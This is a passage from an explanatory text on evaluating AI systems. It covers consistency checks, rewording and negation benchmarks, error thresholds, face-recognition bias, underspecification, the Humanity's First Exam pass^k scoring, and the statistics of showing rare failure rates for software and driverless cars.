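The forecasts concerned events that had since happened, so the researchers could also compare consistency with accuracy. Across forecasters, the average inconsistency score correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and at 0.49 on questions written from news articles. Lower is better on both scores, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Part of this correlation arises because better models tend to do better at everything. A model's error rate on a set of college-level exam questions correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two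 sets of questions. In this small set of forecasters, the average inconsistency score was therefore a slightly better guide to accuracy than a general exam.

The rules differed a lot in how strongly obeying them correlated with accuracy. The correlations were highest, at 0.92 and 0.71, for the rule that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that obeyed the rule more closely were somewhat less accurate.

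One likely reason is that even a forecaster that knows nothing can easily satisfy some rules. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question obeys seven of the ten, including negation and paraphrase. It breaks the other three, which had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. Under two of these, the probability that several events all happen must equal a product of simpler probabilities. Under the third, the probability of "P or Q" must equal the probability of P plus the probability of Q without P.

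Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this by calculating how often a rule would hold by chance. Two yes/no answers can combine in four ways, and three of these satisfy "at least one is yes", so the chance level is 75 per cent. A model that satisfies the rule with probability 80 per cent has made only a fifth of the possible improvement over chance, since (0.80 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.2.

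### Rewording compared with repetition

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A tester who rewords a question and gets a different answer therefore needs to know whether the rewording caused the change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, tested this with four older models, each on three sets of questions. Each model answered every question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording.

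In eleven of the twelve settings, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, a small Qwen model's answers disagreed in 6.6 per cent of repetitions and 17.2 per cent of rewordings. The exception was a small Llama model on factual questions, which got only about 1 per cent of them right and so had few correct answers to lose. The chance that all five of five attempts succeed (pass^k with k = 5) was also between 0.5 and 11.3 percentage points lower when each attempt used a different wording. Repeating one prompt therefore overstates how reliable a model will be for users who phrase things their own way.

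The kind of rewording matters too. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) presents CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 question families, each with an original question and four rewordings. One original states that if it is raining then the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One rewording replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. A third asks whether the ground is not wet, which changes the correct answer to "no". The fourth only rephrases the question in the passive.

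Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly in only 60.3 per cent of families. If it had a 98.9 per cent chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, that second figure would be about 95 per cent. The extra errors came from the rewordings, mostly the logical ones. The model answered 98.7 per cent of the passive versions correctly, but only 84.6 per cent of the double negations and 72.4 per cent of the contrapositives. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model trained to reason step by step, answered all five versions correctly in 96.9 per cent of families.

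A higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4 per cent but left the larger GPT-5.4's at 86.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 rose from 50 to 94 per cent on families with stacked negations but fell from 92 to 20 per cent on families about "all" and "some". In the "all" and "some" category, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions and was wrong each time.

These results depend on an answer key, despite the benchmark's name. Gu and Chen call a family consistent only if all five answers are correct, so a model that made the same mistake in all five would count as inconsistent. The collapse on "all" and "some" shows why the key matters. A model that answered "Cannot be determined" to all five versions would pass a check without a key, because negating a question leaves that answer unchanged and the model would never contradict itself.

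### Results on newer models

Some models now rarely break the simplest rules. *OptimismBench* (2026), which does not cover the newest systems, reports no violations by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3 on 50 English items testing the rule that two things together are never more probable than one of them alone. The same models broke a different rule, that a forecast should keep moving in one direction as a dose increases, in 29 to 33 per cent of cases. That rule rests on knowledge of the subject rather than on logic, so a violation is a less certain sign of error.

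Some models break even the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one, and the size of the deviation depends on how the tester obtains the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a deviation of 0.122 for Qwen3.8-27B when the model stated its probabilities in words, and 0.293 when the testers took them from the probabilities of the first word of its answer. A specialised decision model called Jev did better, at 0.064, but the probabilities it gave to three mutually exclusive options that cover every case exceeded one by a total of 0.14.

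In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models a harder task. Suppose a report comes from a source that may be careful or careless. After reading the source's record, a model says there is a 70 per cent chance that the source is careful. It also says the report has a 90 per cent chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50 per cent chance if the source is careless. The overall chance that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, or 78 per cent. If the model answers 70 per cent when asked for this chance directly, it contradicts itself. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

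The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the implied ones by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest average gap, equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50 per cent. When the prompt stated every number, so that the task was a calculation, all seven models were close to consistent. The gaps grew when the models had to turn descriptions such as "most sources are careful" into numbers, and grew most when a claim also had several parts.

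Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to find out which gaps were random. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Much of Gemini's gap persisted under every wording. Models that reasoned longer were not more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer (a token is a word or part of one), while three less consistent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

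Because each item had a computable right answer, Potash could also test whether the gap identifies a single model's wrong answers, which is more useful to that model's users than a ranking of forecasters. Larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The study is a preprint by one author, and its comparisons rest on fewer than a hundred items.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a "not" into ordinary questions that models had answered correctly. One question asked for the capital of Spain, so any city except Madrid became a correct answer. Across eight models, the answer stayed the same in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in about 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 per cent. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.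 "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a person might take the "not" for a typing error, although Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for ambiguity.

### What a violation proves

If two answers break a rule that correct answers must obey, at least one of them is wrong. For probabilities, the check also gives a minimum for the total error. Suppose the best possible forecast for an event is p, and a system gives probability a to the event and b to its opposite. The two errors, |a − p| and |b − (1 − p)|, must add up to at least |a + b − 1|. If both forecasts are 60 per cent, the errors total at least 20 percentage points whatever p is, so at least one forecast is off by 10 points or more. The check doesn't show which one. It also sets no maximum on the total error, and when a and b add up to 1, the minimum is zero.

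These tests assume that the rule applies to the questions. For example, Fluri and colleagues present two questions as paraphrases, one asking whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below 50 per cent "by 2035" and the other whether it will do so "before 2035". A careful reader could take "by 2035" to include part of that year and give the two questions slightly different probabilities. That would justify a gap of one or two percentage points, but not twenty. Similarly, a transitivity test needs a relation that passes along a chain, such as "heavier than" rather than "similar to".

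Tests that reword text automatically can report failures that are not the model's mistakes. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 with 36 of their rules, and the answers broke the rule in 18 per cent of them. They checked 937 of these violations by hand and found that about 60 per cent were real mistakes by the model. In the rest, the rule did not fit the text, for example because the change had altered its meaning. The share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent depending on the rule and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool. If the 60 per cent held for all the violations, about 11 per cent of the tests would have found real mistakes. The tests still found some failures that ordinary tests with labelled answers had missed.

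It helps to screen out rewordings that change the meaning. Faghih and colleagues had other models do this, and people who examined 1,072 pairs agreed with the models' judgements in 97 to 98 per cent of cases. But a strong model may contradict itself in only 1 per cent of cases, so even a 2 per cent rate of faulty rewordings could produce more apparent violations than real contradictions do.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same group as Cho's study, points out that the cause of a genuine violation may lie among billions of weights, which makes it hard to repair. The developer can filter the outputs or change the prompt, but that may leave the fault in place.

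### Systems that are consistent and wrong

None of the consistency checks that a tester is likely to try would reveal the invoice network's fault with exactly €10,000. The company could reword the payment request, ask whether the invoice needs a signature and then whether it can go out without one, and check that raising an amount never turns "hold" into "pay". The network would pass all three checks because it applies the same slightly wrong rule every time.

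It is easy to build a forecaster that never contradicts itself. The forecaster lists every way that events could turn out, gives each a weight so that the weights add up to one, and answers any question by adding the weights of the outcomes in which the event happens. Its answers will obey every rule of probability, whatever the weights are. It could put 98 per cent on a candidate who withdrew last week and 1 per cent on each of the two who remain. A trader who knew only the forecaster's odds could not make a sure profit by betting against it, but one who knew about the withdrawal could take nearly all its money by betting against that candidate.

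Models can be consistent and still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated. As models grew larger, errors that vary between attempts became much rarer, but these repeated errors stayed as frequent or became more so. Repeating a question therefore catches a smaller share of larger models' mistakes. Models of different kinds often make different repeated errors, so a second model of a different kind can help find them. In Potash's tests, even answers that were almost perfectly consistent with one another had an average error equivalent to 5 to 10 percentage points near 50 per cent, depending on the model.

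Consistency is evidence of accuracy mainly because a system that guesses or reasons badly will usually contradict itself. A developer can weaken that connection by training for consistency. Suppose a system gives a probability of 90 per cent to an event that will happen and 40 per cent to the event not happening. Training could make the system pass the consistency check either by lowering the 40 to 10, which would make it more accurate, or by lowering the 90 to 60, which would make it less accurate.

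Two experiments suggest that improvements of this kind do not carry over to other checks. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answers linked questions and then adjusts its answers to the values a trader would choose. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on the other rules or in accuracy. Neither experiment changed a model's weights, so training might work better. But Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on the consistency measure without forecasting any better, and they suggest having an adversary invent new checks that it expects the model to fail.

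Developers who want to both train and test a system for consistency can hold some rules out of training, as they do with test examples. They should hold out rules that a trivial strategy would break. If they train on negation and test on paraphrase, a system that has learned to answer 50 per cent to everything will satisfy both rules.

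## Tests of recognition

Tests of recognition nearly always need an answer key, because logic alone can't establish what is in a photograph, though it can show that two forecasts clash. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the obvious way to summarise the results, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake that may have very different consequences.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

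Suppose the invoice company buys a second system to recognise forged invoices. The company receives 100,000 invoices a year, of which 100 are forgeries. The system gives each invoice a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious ones, and a clerk inspects every invoice that scores above a threshold. A genuine invoice above the threshold is a false positive, and a forgery below it is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of genuine invoices that the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of forgeries that it misses. With invented but realistic figures, three thresholds might compare like this:

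| Threshold | Forgeries missed (of 100) | Genuine invoices flagged (of 99,900) | Forgeries as a share of flagged invoices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 95.00% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 999 | 8.3% | 98.99% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 100 | 37.5% | 99.86% |
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | – | 99.90% |

Every row shows the same network at a different threshold. Raising the threshold gives the clerks fewer false alarms but lets more forgeries through. Accuracy is highest in the last row, even though the system is useless to the company at that threshold. Only one invoice in a thousand is a forgery, so a system that calls everything genuine is right 999 times in a thousand. When a target is rare, high accuracy alone is almost no evidence that a system can recognise it.

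The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed forgery costs €5,000 and an unnecessary inspection costs €10, the mistakes in the first row cost about €55,000 a year and those in the second about €60,000, so the company should choose the first threshold, even though it is the least accurate. If an unnecessary inspection costs €20, the first row costs about €105,000 and the second about €70,000, so the second threshold is better.

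The fourth column also depends on how common forgeries are. At a threshold of 0.6, fewer than one flagged invoice in ten is a forgery. If a tenth of all invoices were forgeries, the same network and threshold would catch 9,000 of them and flag 900 genuine invoices, so about 91 per cent of flagged invoices would be forgeries. A developer may fill a test set with forgeries to have enough of them to measure the false negative rate. That rate can carry over to real use if the test forgeries resemble real ones, but the 91 per cent will not carry over, because forgeries are rarer in real use.

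Two systems are also hard to compare if each developer chooses its own threshold. One system may miss fewer forgeries only because it flags more items overall, including genuine ones. A fair comparison sets one of the two error rates to the same value for both systems and compares the other.

### Face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, compares face recognition programs submitted by developers. It runs them on large collections of photographs that it keeps to itself, so developers can't train their programs on the test. In the simplest task, the program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. A false positive lets an impostor through, and a false negative turns away the passport's owner. NIST sets each program's threshold to give the same low false positive rate and then compares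 the false negative rates.

A harder task is to search a database for a face. If a program wrongly matches one pair of photographs in a million, a passport gate will rarely admit an impostor. But if the police use it to search a million photographs for someone who isn't among them, they will get one false match per search on average. A search therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which makes the program more likely to miss people who are in the database. NIST reported in 2018 that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2 per cent of searches, down from 4 per cent in 2014.

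An overall average can hide large differences between groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST measured these differences in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), using 189 programs and more than 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. In comparisons of two photographs, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces far more often than white faces. False negative rates differed much less, often by less than a factor of 3.

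Some programs developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs are part of the cause. The differences also varied so much between programs that a general finding about face recognition, particularly one from 2019, can't replace measuring the program someone is about to buy.

Using a single threshold for everyone turns such a difference into unequal treatment. Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 in one group and one pair in 1,000 in another. If nine comparisons in ten involve the first group, the overall rate is about one in 9,200, which is well above the first group's rate and only about a ninth of the second's. The tester can detect this only by labelling the photographs by group and counting each group's errors separately.

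### Fifty networks with the same score

Even separate counts cover only the kinds of picture in the test set. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed how much a test score can leave unproved. They trained 50 networks of one common design on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The networks had the same training pictures and procedure, and differed only in the random numbers used in training, including the starting values of their weights.

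The networks performed almost identically on the standard test, classifying 75.9 per cent of the pictures correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. (The standard deviation measures spread, and typically about two thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The researchers then ran stress tests with altered or unusual pictures. On pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times that on the standard test. All 50 networks were tested on the same tens of thousands of pictures, so chance differences in the pictures cannot explain a spread of that size.

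D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out examples. The training pictures determine how a network treats similar pictures, but how it treats pixelated ones depends partly on its random starting values.

The invoice company could run into this without noticing. Suppose it trains 50 copies of its network on the archive, where no amount contains an apostrophe. Thirty copies happen to ignore the apostrophe and read 12'500 correctly, while the other twenty read only the digits after it. All 50 score between 98.9 and 99.1 per cent on held-out invoices. If the company picks the copy with the highest score, it has about a 40 per cent chance of picking a faulty one, the same as if it chose at random.

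Test scores are still useful for choosing between networks when the scores differ by a lot, since a network that reads 99 per cent of invoices correctly is better than one that reads 80 per cent. They stop being useful for choosing among good candidates, where developers rely on them most, because an extra tenth of a point on the standard test is very little help in predicting which candidate will correctly recognise an unfamiliar picture.

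A network that did well on one kind of altered picture did not reliably do well on another, so one stress test is not enough. A developer has to choose stress tests that match the conditions the system will meet. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Networks that differed only in their random starting values performed alike on familiar cameras but less alike on a type of camera missing from the training data.

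Training several copies also lets the developer look for undetermined behaviour with little extra work. If the company ran all 50 copies on a pile of new invoices, including a few from Zürich, the copies would give different answers for the Swiss ones, and the company would know to examine those by hand. This comparison would not reveal a mistake that all 50 copies made.

### Picture questions without the picture

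A stress test alters the picture that accompanies a question. Some experimenters remove the picture altogether to find out whether a high score on picture questions comes from looking at the pictures. If a model choosing among four options gets 25 per cent right without the picture, it is guessing. If it gets much more than that, the questions contain other clues.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) tested leading models on widely used sets of medical questions, with and without the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 answered about 81 per cent correctly with the images and about 68 per cent without them. On questions from another medical journal, *JAMA*, its score fell only from about 87 to about 83 per cent.

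Part of this is legitimate, because the text of a medical question often gives the patient's age, symptoms and history, which a doctor would use too. The researchers therefore also selected *New England Journal* questions that seem impossible to answer without the image. Without the images, GPT-5 still got about 38 per cent of these right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing randomly among five options. A model might do this because the question was in its training data, because it picked the most common disease on the list, or because one option was worded more carefully than the others. These shortcuts would not help a patient whose scan shows something unusual.

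The gap between the two scores roughly shows how much the images contributed. Without images, GPT-5 missed about 32 per cent of the *New England Journal* questions. Adding them raised its score by 13 points, out of a possible 32, to 81 per cent. That score is therefore a poor measure of how well the model reads medical images, though it may be a fair measure of how well it answers these questions.

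Removing the picture shows that a model can pass the test without it, but not whether the model uses the picture when it is there. A model might be able to recognise a fracture from the scan and also guess it from the text. Swapping the picture is a better way to check. *The Illusion of Readiness* describes a test that keeps the question and the options but substitutes an image that makes a different option correct. A model should change its answer if it reads the image, but will keep the old one if it relies on the text. The models' accuracy fell sharply after the swap.

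A tester could run the same check on the invoice network. Suppose the company's landlord charges €9,000 every month, and the network has learned to pay anything with the landlord's logo on it. It gets all the landlord's invoices in the archive right. The tester could cover the amount or replace it with €12,000. If the network still answers "pay" in either case, the tester has found a fault that hundreds of correct answers had hidden.

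### Humanity's First Exam

All these tests measure how often a system is right across many pictures. Someone who relies on the system may care more about whether it is right every time on one kind of picture, even when the picture changes slightly. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind published a benchmark for this called Humanity's First Exam, a play on the name of Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of expert knowledge. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes the new benchmark's subject as "straightforward, everyday questions".

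Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Each family has an original question and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Of the families, 79 combine text with an image and 57 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The models could not search the web or run code.

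The technical report *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the exam's main score, which requires sixteen correct answers per family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest main score, at 92.4 per cent. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent, and the weakest model scored 18.6 per cent.

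### How the exam counts sixteen correct answers

The main score is a version of pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. The more familiar pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds. A model that answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time has a pass@4 of 99.99 per cent and a pass^4 of 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Pass@4 suits a programmer who can try four pieces of code and keep one that works, while pass^4 suits a company that sends four payments and can't take any of them back.

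To estimate pass^4, a tester could ask each question four times and record whether all four answers are right, but that gives only a yes or a no per question and is very noisy. Faisal reports that DeepMind collected six answers to each prompt. The usual estimator makes use of all of them by considering every possible choice of four answers from the six. If n is the number of answers, c the number of correct ones, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k things from n, then

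estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six. If all six are correct, every choice contains only correct answers and the estimate is 1. If five are correct, only 5 of the 15 choices avoid the wrong answer, so the estimate is 1/3. With four correct it is 1/15, and with three or fewer it is zero. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead would give 0.48 for five correct answers out of six, and on average this method overstates the true value.

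The same counting extends to a family, where, as in CRTBench, every version of a question has to be answered correctly. There are 15⁴ = 50,625 ways to choose four of the six answers to each of the four prompts, and the share in which all sixteen answers are right is the product of the four separate estimates. A family with one wrong answer among its 24 scores one third, and a family with one wrong answer on each of two prompts scores one ninth. Family pass^4 is the average of these scores over all 136 families.

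The counterpart, family pass@4, measures what a model can do at least some of the time. All five leaders scored 100 per cent on it. Kelly and colleagues compare the two scores to separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it consistently, and they call the difference between the scores the Family Reliability Gap. The gap ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model. Nearly all of that variation comes from family pass^4. Among twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass@4 ranged only from 98.5 to 100 per cent, so it barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

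### Errors come in clusters

Astra's measured accuracy on a single attempt was 97.8 per cent, or about one wrong answer in 45. If its errors were independent, its chance of sixteen correct answers in a row would be 0.978¹⁶, or 70 per cent. Its family score was 92.4 per cent. A model with independent errors would need to answer about 99.5 per cent of questions correctly to reach that score, since 0.995¹⁶ is about 92 per cent. Someone who knew only the family score might therefore estimate Astra's error rate at one in 200, which is much lower than the measured rate.

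Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families, so the assumption of independence must be false. At 97.8 per cent accuracy, a family of sixteen answers contains 0.35 wrong ones on average. If the errors were independent, 30 per cent of families would fail, with an average of about 1.2 wrong answers in each failed family. Only 7.6 per cent failed, or about ten families out of 136, so each failed family must have contained about 4.6 wrong answers on average.

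The other leaders' errors cluster in the same way. If errors were independent, even 98 per cent accuracy would produce sixteen correct answers in a row only 72 per cent of the time, but all five scored at least 80.5 per cent.

Such figures could arise if the model gets one variant in a family wrong on nearly every attempt and has no trouble with the other three, which would give about four wrong answers in sixteen. The averages also fit a family in which the model gets each variant wrong about one time in four. Asking several times and taking the most common answer will usually correct the errors in the second case, but it won't help when the model gets the same variant wrong every time.

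Clustering also means that family pass^4 is not the chance that a model gets through sixteen different tasks. If a user asks Astra one question from each of sixteen unrelated families, errors on one barely predict errors on the next, and the chance of getting all sixteen right goes back to about 70 per cent. Rojas warns that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks because small errors compound, which is true of long tasks. At 97 per cent per step, with independent errors, a task needs 23 steps before failure becomes more likely than success. The exam contains only single questions, so it doesn't measure how often a model notices and repairs a mistake partway through a task.

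Because answers within a family are correlated, the exam's 3,264 answers per model (544 prompts, six times each) carry much less information than 3,264 independent answers would. Rojas reports that DeepMind accounts for this in its margins of error by resampling the results 10,000 times, each time drawing 136 whole families at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. With 136 families, a score near 92 per cent is uncertain by roughly four or five points in either direction.

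### Where the models failed, and who chose the questions

Visual perception errors accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Mistakes about position, direction or the path of something in an image made up 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 per cent. These shares are less striking given that 58 per cent of the exam's prompts include an image. A model equally bad at prompts with and without images would make 58 per cent of its errors on those with images. A share of at least 73 per cent means the error rate on image prompts was about twice the rate on text prompts, or somewhat higher.

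Answering a question about a neon sign takes some reasoning as well as perception. The model has to split the sign into words, find the third letter of each, name the colours and keep them in order. A wrong list of colours doesn't show which step failed, just as the invoice network's wrong payment didn't. Kelly and colleagues have some evidence that the problem is perception. Letting models reason for longer helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbols, as one would expect if the models were reasoning carefully about something they had misperceived.

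The error rates don't carry over to everyday use, because DeepMind chose questions that models get wrong. Its researchers started from embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media, identified the individual abilities involved, and wrote new questions for each. Between May and June 2026 they tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, giving each model four attempts at each question. They kept a question only if at least one attempt was wrong. This filter is fairly loose, since a question would have a 64 per cent chance of passing it if every model had an independent 5 per cent chance of error on each attempt. Even so, the exam contains a larger share of troublesome questions than an ordinary user would ask.

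The filter also affects comparisons over time. Google says frontier models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Some of that progress may come from the filter, since a question chosen because GPT-5.5 failed it is harder for GPT-5.5 than for a later model with different weaknesses. The filter can't explain differences among models that weren't used for filtering, such as the 12-point gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

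The questions had to be easy for people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt. The leading models scored 96 to 98 per cent, but they also answered the variants, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. A person who miscounts the mugs has probably been careless and will get it right when asked to look again. The exam's results are therefore poor evidence that the best models see less well than people, but better evidence that a model's mistakes can be concentrated where a person wouldn't think to check.

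DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private so that nobody can train a model on them, and it has asked the public to send in more everyday questions that current models get wrong. This should keep the exam difficult, but a question can enter it only after someone has thought of it and seen a model fail.

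## How much a run of passed tests shows

The questions in Humanity's First Exam were included because some model got them wrong. A developer about to release a system, by contrast, has often just seen it pass all its tests, and wants to know how rare its failures must therefore be.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a single use. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate at which the clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The highest rate that they can't rule out is the solution of

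(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the invoice network passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its developer can claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If customers use it a million times a day, that rate still allows about 1,000 failures daily. The developer needs about three million tests without a failure to claim less than one failure in a million uses. If one test fails, the one-in-1,000 claim requires about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000.

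The 95 per cent describes how rarely the method misleads testers, not the probability that this particular network is good. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes the two. If 20 developers each tested a network that fails once in 1,000 uses, about one of them would get 3,000 clean tests by luck. Calculating the probability that a particular network is good requires Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the tests) and updates it with the results.

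The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Averaged over all these rates, the chance of n successes in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of 2n in a row is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system with n successes behind it will succeed on the next n uses as well:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1).

This is just over one half, however large n is. For the next m uses, the formula is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean tests it gives these chances:

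| Further uses | Chance that all of them succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% |
| 30 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

To be 99 per cent sure that a system will not fail during a given period, a developer needs about a hundred times as many passed tests, with no failures, as there will be uses in that period.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than an invoice reader. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known requirement, which allows a civil airliner fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. The requirement exempted software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini considered such exemptions unreasonable where engineers express every other risk in numbers. Even at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft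 flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of operation without failure, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one fail, and one failure would be too little for a reliable estimate.

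Even if developers can extrapolate from past repairs to predict a program's reliability, finding the remaining bugs can take too long. Butler and Finelli used data on a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. The improvement roughly followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug alone.

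Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging slows down like this. Developers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the faults that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Someone with a single copy could ignore such a fault, but with 1.8 million copies in use, it would cause an error somewhere about once a day.

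Systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait of 1.14 million years falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second, but many AI systems are closer to the slow kind. A computer could feed the invoice network millions of photographs in a few weeks. The difficulty is then the test oracle, because each test needs a right answer. A clerk who spends a minute on each invoice and works 1,600 hours a year would need 31 years to supply answers for three million tests.

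### How far a driverless car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report by the US research organisation RAND. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

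This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars had a death rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers do, a developer who wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at 95 per cent confidence would need 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles. Detecting a 20 per cent reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, because injuries are much more common than deaths.

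When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was 220.6 million at the end of March, so at the same pace the fleet would have passed 275 million early in July.

The question about deaths remains open. The 275 million miles are enough only if they include no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also an average for all American roads, whereas Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets in the same areas.

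The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies that its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count this small could be partly luck, but a fleet that should expect nine such crashes would have three or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time, and nine would still be 84 per cent below the human figure.

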